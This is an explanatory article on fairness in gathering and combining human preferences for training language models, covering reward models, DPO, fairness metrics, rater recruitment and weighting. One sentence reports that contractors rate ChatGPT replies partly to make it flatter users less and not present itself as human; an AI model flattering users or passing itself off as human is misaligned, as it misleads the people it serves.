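# Fairness in Collecting and Combining Human Preferences for AI Training

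## How do people's preferences become a training signal?

Fairness in collecting and combining human preferences concerns whose judgments shape the behaviour of language models and how much each person's judgment counts. A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, which makes it fluent but not good at following instructions or avoiding harmful replies. To teach it these skills, developers show people two or more responses to the same request, ask which is better, and train the model towards the kind of response that people picked. The usual form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare the responses, called raters, may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary users, and they often disagree. Because their answers are used to train one model, some step in the training has to combine them into a single result.

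### From two responses to a score

Suppose a user writes that her father is 82 and wants to keep living alone, and asks what she should tell him. The model produces two responses. Response A advises her to respect his wish and lists ways to make the house safer. Response B advises her to invite him to move in with the family. A rater reads both and picks A. The developer stores this as one pairwise comparison, made up of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response.

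InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, is an early, well-documented example of the whole procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers, which the company first used to fine-tune its GPT-3 model. They also ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which was quicker than judging separate pairs because a ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

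Nobody can ask a rater about every response a model produces during training. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, on which the chance of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

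P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function, σ, converts any score difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. As y's lead grows, the probability rises towards 100% without reaching it, and as y falls behind, it drops towards 0%. Conversely, the score difference that matches a given split of opinion is the natural logarithm of the odds. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, about 1.1. A 90% preference gives ln 9, about 2.2.

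The reward model is fitted by finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is larger when the reward model ranks the pair differently from the rater. If 75 of 100 raters choose A and 25 choose B, giving both responses the same score produces a total loss of 69.3. Scoring A higher by ln 3 reduces the loss to its minimum, 56.2, so this is the fitted difference. A difference of 3 raises the loss to 79.9, because the model then assigns a very low probability to the 25 choices of B. Adding ten points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, since predictions depend only on the differences between scores. A score on its own therefore does not measure how good a response is.

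### From scores to a trained model

The developer then trains the language model itself, known at this stage as the policy: for each prompt, a probability distribution over the responses it might give. Training aims to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the policy still answers exactly as the starting model did, and it grows as the policy moves away from that model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

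The number β sets the optimisation strength, which is how far training may move the policy from its starting point in pursuit of reward. If the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, the best solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(β r) and rescales the results to sum to one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses β this way. Many other papers, including the two on InstructGPT and direct preference optimisation, use β for the weight on the penalty, so a large β keeps the policy close to its start.

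Under that formula, the trained policy depends on β and the starting model as well as on the raters' preferences. In the example, if the starting model gives A and B equal probability and the score difference is ln 3, the trained policy at β = 1 gives A 75% of the time, the same as the share of raters who chose it. With the same ratings, it gives A 90% of the time at β = 2 and almost 99% at β = 4. If the starting model had instead favoured B by nine to one, the policy at β = 1 would still give B 75% of the time, even though most raters preferred A.

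Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from how much more or less probable each response has become under the policy than under the starting model. DPO puts those ratios into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of r and adjusts the policy until it fits the raters' choices. This makes training much simpler because it needs no separate reward model, but it relies on the same model of how people choose.

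### The interchangeable rater

Each record in the training data contains a prompt, a winning response and a losing response, but doesn't identify the person who chose between them. The standard loss therefore treats a thousand comparisons from one person the same as one comparison from each of a thousand people. This assumes, as Halpern and colleagues put it, that raters are "interchangeable" and that their conflicting preferences are noisy observations of a common truth. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes RLHF as a search for one ground-truth reward that human choices reflect "up to noise". Most of the fairness problems in this field arise from that assumption.

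Letting the majority of raters outweigh the minority is sometimes reasonable. If one response gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, the other gives Sydney, and a quarter of raters pick Sydney, those raters have made a mistake. Outweighing them wrongs nobody, and pooling many judgments is a good way to cancel individual errors. Rafailov and colleagues similarly note that a developer may want a model to know about a misconception that half the population holds, but not to repeat it in half of its answers.

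The case of the father who wants to live alone is different, because a rater who thinks that grown children should take in an ageing parent chooses B deliberately and would choose it again tomorrow. Yet a 75–25 split produces the same score difference, ln 3, whether every rater leans towards A but chooses B a quarter of the time, or a quarter of the raters always prefer B. The score describes everybody fairly well in the first case, but in the second it is a compromise between two groups, and choosing that compromise over others needs a justification. Conitzer and colleagues point out that pooling data from people who differ already combines their preferences, but opaquely. Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the fitted scores rank responses as the Borda count does, a voting rule that orders options by how often people prefer each to a randomly drawn alternative.

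The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they had split in the same proportion on every pair of responses, that split would have been about 84 to 16. The figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness, close calls between similar responses, or settled differences of opinion.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tried to predict the choices of the fifth. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters whose choices had gone into the training. So within that pool, on average, some raters' choices predicted those of others fairly well. This is some evidence for the assumption, but it is limited because all the raters came through two hiring services, more than 96% of the data was in English, and most of the prompts were everyday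 requests to draft, brainstorm or rewrite something. An average over tasks like these could easily hide a group that loses on the few prompts where values differ. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on cases where people disagree about what the model should do, and write that their procedure fits the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

### What human feedback still does in late 2026

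Human comparisons are no longer the only source of the training signal. For mathematics and programming, developers can often have a program check whether an answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and use the result as the reward. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, alongside RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model does the judging. AI feedback removes the bottleneck of human labelling. In constitutional AI, a well-known form of it, the judging model follows a written list of principles. Other developers have the judge score responses against a rubric, a set of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) makes a sensible distinction: automatic checks are cheaper and less subjective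 where they exist, while rubrics are most useful for things like the quality of an explanation, safety or teaching, which no outside test can decide.

People still take part in training, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The successor models came out in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the part of the new card that covers training. OpenAI also employs human "AI trainers", according to a report by the news site 404 Media, which Schwartz (2026) relayed in September in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*. These sources don't show how much of the signal comes from human choices.

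Human preferences also enter training indirectly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which deals with emotionally supportive conversation, uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses to train a model that writes rubrics. For each conversation, this model drafts a set of weighted criteria, and a second language model scores both responses against them. The rubric writer earns a higher reward when its criteria favour the response that people preferred. Rubrics shaped by these human choices can then be used to judge responses. Written principles can also bring people's preferences into training. Anthropic says that it trains its models towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and somebody has to decide what goes into such a document. Conitzer and colleagues point out that constitutional AI leaves open who has a say in the principles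 and how to reconcile disagreements about them.

Automatic checks have taken over tasks that have a right answer, where treating a dissenting rater as mistaken does little harm. Human judgment, direct or indirect, remains important for tone, advice, sensitive subjects and other matters that no program can verify. The assumption that raters are interchangeable is weakest on these matters.

### Where unequal treatment can enter

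Unequal treatment can begin with the selection of raters. If few of them come from families in which elderly parents live with their children, response B will lose more often than it would among the people who use the model. During measurement, a rater who thinks the right advice depends on the father's health still has to pick A or B, and only the vote is recorded. Aggregation then turns a 75–25 split into one score difference, regardless of why the raters disagreed. Optimisation determines how much the smaller group's preference still affects what the model writes.

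These effects can build on each other. Suppose users are evenly split between responses A and B, while raters favor A 75 to 25. A reward model fitted to the users would score the two responses equally, and a policy that started out balanced would stay balanced at any value of β. If the reward model were fitted to the raters instead, the same policy would give A almost 99% of the time at β = 4. *Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes how the damage may keep growing after release. People the system serves badly may use it less, so they supply less data for the next round of training, and the next model fits them worse. In the chapter's example, which is illustrative and not taken from a deployed system, a 10% bias in sampling can become a 40% gap in performance after one such cycle.

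## What would it mean to treat raters fairly, and how is it measured?

Treating raters fairly can mean four things: giving people an equal chance of being asked, measuring their preferences equally accurately, giving their answers equal influence on the result, and serving them equally well with the finished model. Someone who complains that a model ignores people like her could be objecting to a failure in any of these. A developer who meets one of these demands may have to violate another.

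In the example of the 82-year-old father, suppose a developer draws 100 raters by lottery from the model's users, records each rater's settled view, and counts each vote once. The raters split 75 to 25 for response A (respect his wish) over response B (invite him to move in), so a strongly optimised model gives A almost every time. The 25 raters who prefer B almost never get the advice they think is right, even though there was nothing wrong with how the developer chose raters, recorded their views or counted their votes.

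To serve both camps equally with one model, the developer would have to make it give A half the time. That requires equal scores for A and B, which means counting each vote for B three times. Raters would then no longer have equal influence, and the share of people who get the response they favour would fall from about 75% to 50%.

Accuracy and an equal chance of being asked can conflict too. If a group makes up a tenth of users, a lottery for 1,000 raters would select about 100 of its members and 900 other people, so the estimate of the group's views would have three times the sampling error of the estimate for everyone else. Recruiting 500 from each side makes the two estimates equally precise, but gives each member of the smaller group nine times as high a chance of being asked as other users. A fair lottery also doesn't guarantee equal influence, because some raters complete far more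 comparisons than others. The textbook chapter *Whose?* points out that giving each person the same total weight would correct this but make the result noisier, since people who answered a handful of questions would count as much as people who answered hundreds.

### Fair rules and fair results

*Whose?* distinguishes process fairness, such as a lottery with one vote each, from outcome fairness, such as equal service for everyone. It shows how the two can conflict using academic peer review, where reviewers bid for the papers they would like to review. If all bids have the same weight, senior researchers get the better papers because they bid more shrewdly. Giving extra weight to junior researchers' bids evens out the results but treats the two groups' bids differently. The chapter advises putting outcomes first where the stakes are high, as in healthcare or hiring, and process first where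 they are low, as in entertainment. This is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, which one person asks for film tips and another for advice about a dying parent.

Equal service isn't desirable when one side is mistaken, as the raters who picked Sydney were. The standard measures don't distinguish such errors from real differences of opinion.

### Agreement rates

Most of those measures concern results. They start from the agreement rate, which Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, define for a group g as

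a(g) = comparisons on which the reward model scores the rater's preferred response higher ÷ all comparisons made by members of g

Two summaries follow:

agreement gap = highest a(g) − lowest a(g)

worst-group agreement = lowest a(g)

The gap between groups and worst-group agreement are affected differently by levelling down. If a developer made the model worse for every group except the worst-served, the gap would close without helping anyone, but worst-group agreement would not change.

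The rate of agreement with a reward model is only a rough guide to how well the finished model serves someone. The rate pools a group's comparisons, so members who make more comparisons have more influence on it. If one member makes 90 comparisons and the reward model matches 80% of them, while another makes 10 and it matches 40%, the group's rate is 76%, although the average for the two people is 60%. The rate also gives a choice between two nearly identical emails the same weight as a choice about an ageing parent. It ignores the size of the score difference, which matters greatly in training. At β = 1, a policy that starts out equally likely to give either of two responses would end up giving the higher-scoring one 52% of the time if its lead were 0.1, and 95% of the time if its lead were 3.

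People are also inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among raters, lists measures of how consistently raters answer. If a rater gives her settled answer 90% of the time and slips otherwise, she will repeat her own choice on only 82% of repeated questions, and no model can be expected to match more than 90% of her choices. A low agreement rate may therefore result from a biased model, a confusing task or a tired rater.

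### Ten raters and six numbers

Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Equity*, compare individuals instead of groups, and borrow indices that economists use to describe unequal incomes. Write a_i for the model's agreement with person i, ā for the mean across people and n for the number of people. Then

Gini coefficient = (sum of |a_i − a_j| over all i and j) ÷ (2n²ā)

Atkinson index = 1 − (1/ā) × [mean of a_i^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

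Both are zero when the model agrees equally with everyone. The parameter ε sets how heavily the Atkinson index weighs the people the model agrees with least. At ε = 1, the index is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean of the a_i to ā. As ε grows without limit, the index approaches one minus the ratio of the lowest a_i to ā.

Suppose a reward model agrees with nine raters on 75% of comparisons and with a tenth on 55%. For the tenth rater, the model does barely better than a coin toss, which would match anyone's choices half the time. The tenth rater's agreement rate differs from each of the other nine by 20 points, so the differences total 360 when each pair is counted in both directions. Dividing by 2 × 100 × 73, where 100 is the number of raters squared and 73 is the mean agreement rate, gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.025, where 0 means the model agrees equally with every rater.

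| Measure | Value for the ten raters | What it is blind to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement | 73% | How agreement is spread |
| Agreement gap | 20 points | Everyone between the two extremes; the overall level |
| Worst agreement | 55% | Everyone except the worst-served |
| Gini coefficient | 0.025 | The overall level; who is at the bottom |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0.004 | The overall level; largely, a single badly served person |
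| Atkinson index, ε unlimited | 0.25 | Everyone except the worst-served, apart from their effect on the mean |

A developer could truthfully report a mean agreement rate of 73% and a Gini coefficient of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and few readers would suspect a problem. The scale is misleading here because agreement rates rarely fall far below 50%, whereas incomes can fall to zero. If all the rates lie between 50% and 100%, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed about 0.17. If the calculation counts only agreement above the 50% expected from a coin toss, the tenth rater has 5 percentage points, the others have 25, and the coefficient triples to 0.078.

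Using errors instead of agreement also changes the numbers. Gowaikar and colleagues write their formulas for errors but apply them to accuracy on two of their three datasets. The effect on the Gini coefficient is moderate; on the ten raters' errors, 25% and 45%, it is 0.067. The Atkinson index with unlimited ε depends on the lowest value, so using errors instead of accuracy makes it reflect the best-served person rather than the worst-served.

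*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) proposes reporting an index of how much the results of different fairness measures vary for the same groups. Readers would learn from it that the choice of measure matters, but not which measure to trust.

### The measures on real data

*From Efficiency to Equity* reports such conflicts in real data. Gowaikar and colleagues compared a version of CLIP, a general model that relates images to text, with PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of AI-generated images in the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Among people represented in the training data who had more than 20 test comparisons, accuracy was 51% for CLIP and 65% for PickScore. PickScore was fairer by its Gini coefficient (0.08 against 0.11) and by its Kuznets ratio, which divides the total for the best-served fifth by the total for the worst-served fifth (2.4 against 3.5). But it was slightly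 less fair by the Atkinson index with unlimited ε (0.95 against 0.93), and the gap between the best- and worst-served person was 92 points for both models.

An Atkinson index of 0.95 means that the lowest accuracy was about a twentieth of the mean, or roughly 3%. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, because random guessing over more than 20 comparisons would do this badly less than once in 10,000 attempts. Either this rater's preferences are the opposite of the model's, or the recorded choices are systematically wrong. These explanations call for opposite responses, but the index cannot distinguish between them.

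In a second dataset, 22 people in a deliberately diverse panel compared street views of Montreal. The models treated them almost equally, with a Gini coefficient of only about 0.01, but served them all poorly, agreeing with the panel just 50 to 52% of the time.

In the third dataset, 1,000 people each rated the same 100 jokes, so differences in the amount of data cannot explain the inequality. A method called Mehestan, which rescales each person's scores using everyone else's, gave a Gini coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.14 for simpler rescaling. Gowaikar and colleagues suggest that such methods may contribute to fairness. However, Mehestan's mean squared error was 0.89, compared with 0.27 for simpler rescaling, and the largest difference in error between two people was 2.19, compared with 0.76. The new scale may account for some of these increases, but a lower Gini coefficient is weak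 evidence of fairness when the average error has tripled.

### Individuals, groups and noise

Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, while group fairness requires equal averages across groups such as women and men. *Whose?* calls the two fundamentally incompatible, though its example depends on groups that differ in the features that make cases similar. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) more usefully treats them as parts of one total. It measures inequality with indices that, unlike the Gini coefficient, split exactly into a part between groups and a part within groups. The index in its experiments is half the variance divided by the squared mean.

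Suppose the ten raters belong to two groups of five. The model agrees with everyone in the first group on 75% of comparisons. The second group has four raters at 75% and the rater at 55%, so its average is 71%. The group averages differ by 4 points, while individuals differ by as much as 20. The variance across the ten raters is 36, of which 4 is between the groups and 32 is within them, so comparing only the groups would miss eight-ninths of the inequality.

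The developer could close the gap between the groups by raising agreement with the four well-served members of the second group to 80%. Both groups would then average 75%, but the tenth rater would still be at 55%, and the index of total inequality would be about a third higher than before. Some would call this an improvement because nobody is worse off, but it does nothing for the tenth rater, who has the grievance. Speicher and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Among models that meet the same accuracy requirement, minimising only the difference between groups increases total inequality, unless the model with the least total inequality also has the smallest group difference.

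Dividing raters into finer groups reveals more of the inequality, but the groups quickly become very small. Six yes-or-no traits define 64 groups, more than the number of raters who worked on InstructGPT. Estimates for small groups are noisy, and *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this noise makes common measures of group differences, including the gap, too high on average. Suppose a reward model's true agreement rate is 70% for each of ten groups. An auditor who tests 50 comparisons per group should still expect to measure a gap of about 20 points. With 5,000 comparisons per group, the expected gap falls to about 2 points.

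Auditors can correct the variance by subtracting the amount that sampling error contributes on average. Among the ten raters, the usual sample variance is 40. If each rater made 50 comparisons, sampling error alone would contribute about 39, so there would be almost no evidence of real inequality. If each made 1,000, it would contribute about 2. Lum and colleagues add a second correction for bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, because resampling adds more noise. On a standard dataset about incomes, apparently significant disparities were no longer significant after these corrections. Auditors can also avoid the noise by leaving out small groups, but that excludes people whom developers are already likely to overlook.

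### Which groups should an audit compare?

Raters are usually grouped by demographics, and there is a good case for this. People have long faced discrimination along these lines, and preferences do differ between demographic groups on average. Li and colleagues analysed PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people around the world talked to language models and reported what they value in a response. Preferences differed most clearly by religion, location and ethnicity. For instance, Black and African participants tended to give more weight to creativity and personalisation. *Whose preferences?*, which examines how people think moderators should treat comments about different groups, found significant gaps by race, age, political stance, education and LGBTQ+ identity.

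*A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) deliberately departs from equal influence. It gives raters extra weight when they judge texts that target their own group, on the grounds that they may know more about the harm.

However, demographics do little to predict what a particular person will choose. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a model to predict which online comments each of 5,002 Americans would label toxic. They then added components shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. The model predicted answers no better with the real groups than with random groups or no groups. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behaviour from a group's average. But the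 model had already learned from each person's own answers, so the experiment shows only that adding demographics did not detectably improve predictions beyond what those answers provided.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to predict individual raters' answers on five tasks, such as judging politeness or offensiveness, with 2,614 raters in all. For raters in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding only an identification number improved them much more. The gains from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits, which suggests that the model was using the combination to identify individuals. For raters whose answers the model had never seen, demographics barely helped. All the raters were from the United States, and they rated single texts or conversations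 instead of choosing between responses. The paper also cites an experiment by Fleisig and colleagues (2023) in which demographics helped and identification numbers did not.

These results are strong evidence against predicting a person's preferences from her group, for example by having a language model imagine how a Hispanic woman of 40 would vote. They are much weaker evidence against auditing by group, because a trait can predict individual preferences poorly and still identify a minority that is badly served. Suppose 90% of raters belong to group X, in which 60% prefer response A, and the rest belong to group Y, in which 40% do. Guessing A for everyone is right 58% of the time, and knowing each person's group raises this only to 60%. Yet a reward model that favours A agrees with group X on 60% of such choices and with group Y on 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points. The 2023 experiment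 had too few people in its smallest groups to rule out such cases, with only 23 non-binary participants.

The alternative is to group people by their answers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a short description of a person's values from some of their ratings, and a second model to predict their other ratings from that description. To form preference groups, it searched 100 such descriptions for the few that together best predicted everyone's ratings, then assigned each person to the one that fitted best. On all three large datasets with demographic information, these clusters predicted ratings better than the best single demographic trait, using no more groups. In a survey of American political opinion, the clusters largely reproduced the split between liberals and conservatives. In ratings of chatbot conversations,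 they cut across demographic groups and separated people by their tolerance for offensive language.

Grouping raters by their preferences, rather than by demographics, comes closer to describing the harm when a training signal overrides a minority, because the people overridden are those who hold the minority preference, whatever their age or ethnicity. Sorensen and colleagues add that it may be more justifiable to represent people by values they endorse than by traits they never chose.

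But the clusters can be arbitrary, because the researcher decides how many to form. Two clusters kept 60% of the usable information about raters in the chatbot data and 51% in the opinion survey, but clustering worked less well for hate speech and moral judgments. Sorensen and colleagues cannot fully tell whether the method missed the right groups there or the disagreements don't divide into a few groups. Raters with different values can also give the same ratings, so the written description is partly a guess in those cases. An auditor who forms clusters and measures agreement on the same comparisons will exaggerate the gap, because sorting people by their answers partly sorts them by whether they agree with the model. Using separate comparisons for the two steps prevents this.

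Demographic groups have the advantage that an auditor can define them before seeing any answers, and their members can recognise themselves in the results and object to them. Sorensen and colleagues recommend collecting demographic information to check for disparities, even though it predicts ratings poorly. An audit can reasonably use answers to find where people disagree and demographics to find who is disadvantaged. Both uses require a record of who gave each answer. Gowaikar and colleagues point out that several prominent preference datasets, including Helpful and Harmless, WebGPT and Safe RLHF, lack this record.

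## Who gets asked, and who is left out?

Developers find raters in several ways, and each misses different people. A company can hire contractors, often through an agency, and train them for long stretches of work. It can post short paid tasks on a crowdwork platform such as Prolific, where anyone who has signed up and meets the conditions may take part. For specialised subjects, it can hire people with professional skills. It can also collect the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that ordinary users give to responses.

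Clicks come from people who use the product, but only from those who choose to click. If users are evenly divided between two styles of answer, and fans of one style are three times as likely to click, that style gets 75 percent of the clicks. A developer who saw only the clicks could not tell whether most users preferred that style or its fans were just more likely to click.

Paid rating work tends to require schooling and English. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that raters are expected to have a suitable level of education and excellent English so that their feedback is of high quality. This is reasonable for judging a summary of an English contract, but it also excludes most of the world's people from judging how a chatbot should talk about family, religion or grief. Recruiting professionals also partly selects for those who need a job. The Reuters Institute's *Meet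 the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes how Khaleda Khan spent four to five months looking for entry-level media work in Canada before joining xAI as a trainer for its chatbot, Grok.

### InstructGPT's raters

InstructGPT is still a useful case because OpenAI described its raters in some detail. Ouyang and colleagues found about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The screening test favoured candidates who agreed with OpenAI's researchers on at least about 75% of judgments. OpenAI also graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts and asked for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. It used that last question to seek a varied team because, for legal reasons, it could not hire contractors by demographic criteria.

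Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. These percentages are rough, since each person accounts for about five points, but a question about an 82-year-old father would still have gone mostly to people under 35.

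OpenAI's researchers and customers also shaped the data. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers who tried the models on OpenAI's website supplied most of the prompts, and for most of the project they came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Raters were unlikely to see the kinds of questions that these customers didn't think to ask.

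To see whether the results depended on which raters it had chosen, OpenAI hired more contractors from the same suppliers without screening them. The new contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. This is only weak evidence that the original team was representative, because GPT-3 failed to follow instructions more often, and people who disagree about how to treat ageing parents can easily agree that a response should answer the question.

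### What is known about raters in 2025 and 2026

The pools have since grown much larger. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on 22 September, reports, citing an internal document, that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI and told Cox that it hires them for their "expertise and judgement". *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published on 14 September, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, without usernames, and rate and critique the replies. Among other things, they train ChatGPT to flatter its users less and not to present itself as human.

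These figures for OpenAI come from leaked documents and anonymous workers. Neither a head count nor a list of tasks, such as the one in Anthropic's September system card, shows how old the raters are, where they live or what they believe. The number of raters is a poor guide to how varied they are, because ten thousand people hired by one agency for similar skills may differ less in outlook than five hundred drawn at random from a single country. Meta has published much more about the raters behind its research dataset Community Alignment, including their countries and pay, but that dataset doesn't show who rates any particular product's responses.

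### When a few people supply most of the comparisons

Even a well-chosen pool can produce a lopsided dataset, because some raters do far more work than others. Suppose 20 raters give 60 comparisons each and 80 give 10 each. The 20 supply 1,200 of the 2,000 comparisons, so a fifth of the raters provide 60% of the data. Suppose also that every comparison involves the same kind of choice as the one about the father, and that the 20 always prefer A while the 80 always prefer B. The outcome then depends on what the developer counts. The last column assumes that the policy initially gives A and B equally often.

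| What counts equally | Share for A | Fitted score difference | Trained policy at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each comparison | 60% | A ahead by ln 1.5, about 0.4 | Gives A 84% of the time |
| Each person | 20% | B ahead by ln 4, about 1.4 | Gives B more than 99% of the time |

Standard training gives every comparison equal weight, so here the model would usually give A even though raters prefer B by four to one. The developer can give every rater equal weight instead by dividing the loss on each comparison by the number of comparisons its rater made. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar for OpenAI's InstructGPT. They divided each ranking's loss by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine responses had the same weight as a ranking of four, even though it yields six times as many pairs. Weighting by rater works only if the dataset records who made each comparison.

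The usual objection, which *Whose?* raises, is that equal weight per person makes the result noisier. How serious this is depends on where the noise comes from. Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision from unequal weights with an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be just as precise:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

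If the errors are random and independent across comparisons, counting by person makes the 2,000 comparisons worth only 1,200. But if the main uncertainty is which people happened to be in the pool, the formula should be applied to people. Counting by comparison then makes the 100 raters worth only 50, because the result depends so heavily on 20 of them, while counting by person keeps the full 100. The objection is therefore weakest on questions of value, where fairness matters most, because someone who answers 60 times will mostly repeat the same outlook.

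As a compromise, the developer could cap the number of comparisons it uses from each person. With a cap of 20, the busiest 20 raters would supply a third of the data instead of 60%. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one customer. But the average customer contributed only about five prompts to the reward model's training data, so a customer at the limit would have counted as much as 37 average customers.

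This matters only if busy raters and occasional ones want different things. They may well, because how much rating work a person takes on depends on income, free time and fluency in the language of the task.

### Asking the most informative question

Human answers are expensive, so developers may use active learning, which means asking whichever question is expected to teach the model most. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of slides for the same Stanford textbook as *Whose?*, gives the basic rule. If the model puts the chance that a rater will choose A at p, the answer carries information in proportion to

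p × (1 − p)

The value of p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. It falls to 0.09 at 90% and to about 0.01 at 99%, since a predictable answer provides little information. According to the slides, well-chosen comparisons can cut annotation costs by 80%, with the largest gains on budgets below 10,000 comparisons.

The rule can miss a minority's disagreement. Suppose nine-tenths of raters choose A over B 90% of the time, and the remaining tenth choose B 90% of the time. The whole pool then picks A 82% of the time, which gives a value of about 0.15. If everyone is indifferent between two nearly identical emails, that pair scores 0.25. The developer will therefore ask about the emails next, although the answer will help nobody, and the choice between A and B will look nearly settled even though a tenth of the raters firmly disagree with the majority.

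The slides also describe a better rule, which favours questions where the model is uncertain but a person could give a clear answer. This rule would drop the emails, but it might not find the dissenters, because an ordinary reward model has only one score per response and cannot represent two groups with clear and opposite views. Once the model has learned the 82–18 split, the remaining disagreement looks like noise, and asking again seems pointless. If a model kept separate estimates for each group, active learning might instead select more members of the small group, because having fewer answers from them would make their estimates less certain. Active learning is therefore not inherently biased against minorities, but it can overlook them when the model treats raters as interchangeable.

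Choosing whom to ask can cause similar trouble. *Whose?* illustrates this with an imagined conference that has 5,000 reviewers and an AI assistant trained on their past reviews. The developer concentrates on "productive" reviewers to get more data per request. One reviewer is a senior professor with little teaching, whose reviews average 800 words. Another is a postdoctoral researcher who works 60 hours a week and writes 400 words at midnight. The shorter reviews may be just as expert, but a developer who equates length with thoroughness will ask the professor twice as often, and the assistant will learn the professor's habits. What people do reflects their circumstances as well as what they know or want, which the chapter calls the inversion problem. It expects reviewers with caring duties and those writing in a second language to lose out in the same way.

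The chapter supports this with a simulation in which sampling by review length serves senior reviewers well and junior ones badly. The simulated senior reviewers write more only because they have more time, so the result follows from how the reviewers were set up. The simulation shows how the mechanism works, but not how common or large the effect is when companies train language models.

### Quotas, strata and weights

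The simplest remedy is a quota, a fixed number of raters from each group. Quotas control only the traits they are set for, and the raters within each group are still whoever volunteers. A quota for 75-year-olds on a crowdwork platform, for example, recruits only those who are comfortable earning small sums online. In the father's case, the most important trait is whether a rater's own family expects to take in its elderly, which quotas for age, gender and ethnicity capture only loosely. Employment law can also limit quotas, as OpenAI found.

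In stratified sampling, the developer lists everyone who could be asked, divides the list into groups, and draws people at random within each group. This avoids volunteers' self-selection at the invitation stage, though some of those invited will still refuse. A company has such a list of its registered users, but not of the wider public its model affects. Stratifying also removes chance variation in how many people are drawn from each group. If a group makes up 2% of users, an ordinary lottery for 1,000 places would usually select between 11 and 29 of its members, while a stratified draw would select exactly 20. But with only 20 people, the margin of error on a question that splits them evenly would still be about 22 percentage points either way. *Whose?* recommends a guaranteed minimum from every group, with active learning allowed within each, even though the developer will need more questions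 to reach the same overall accuracy.

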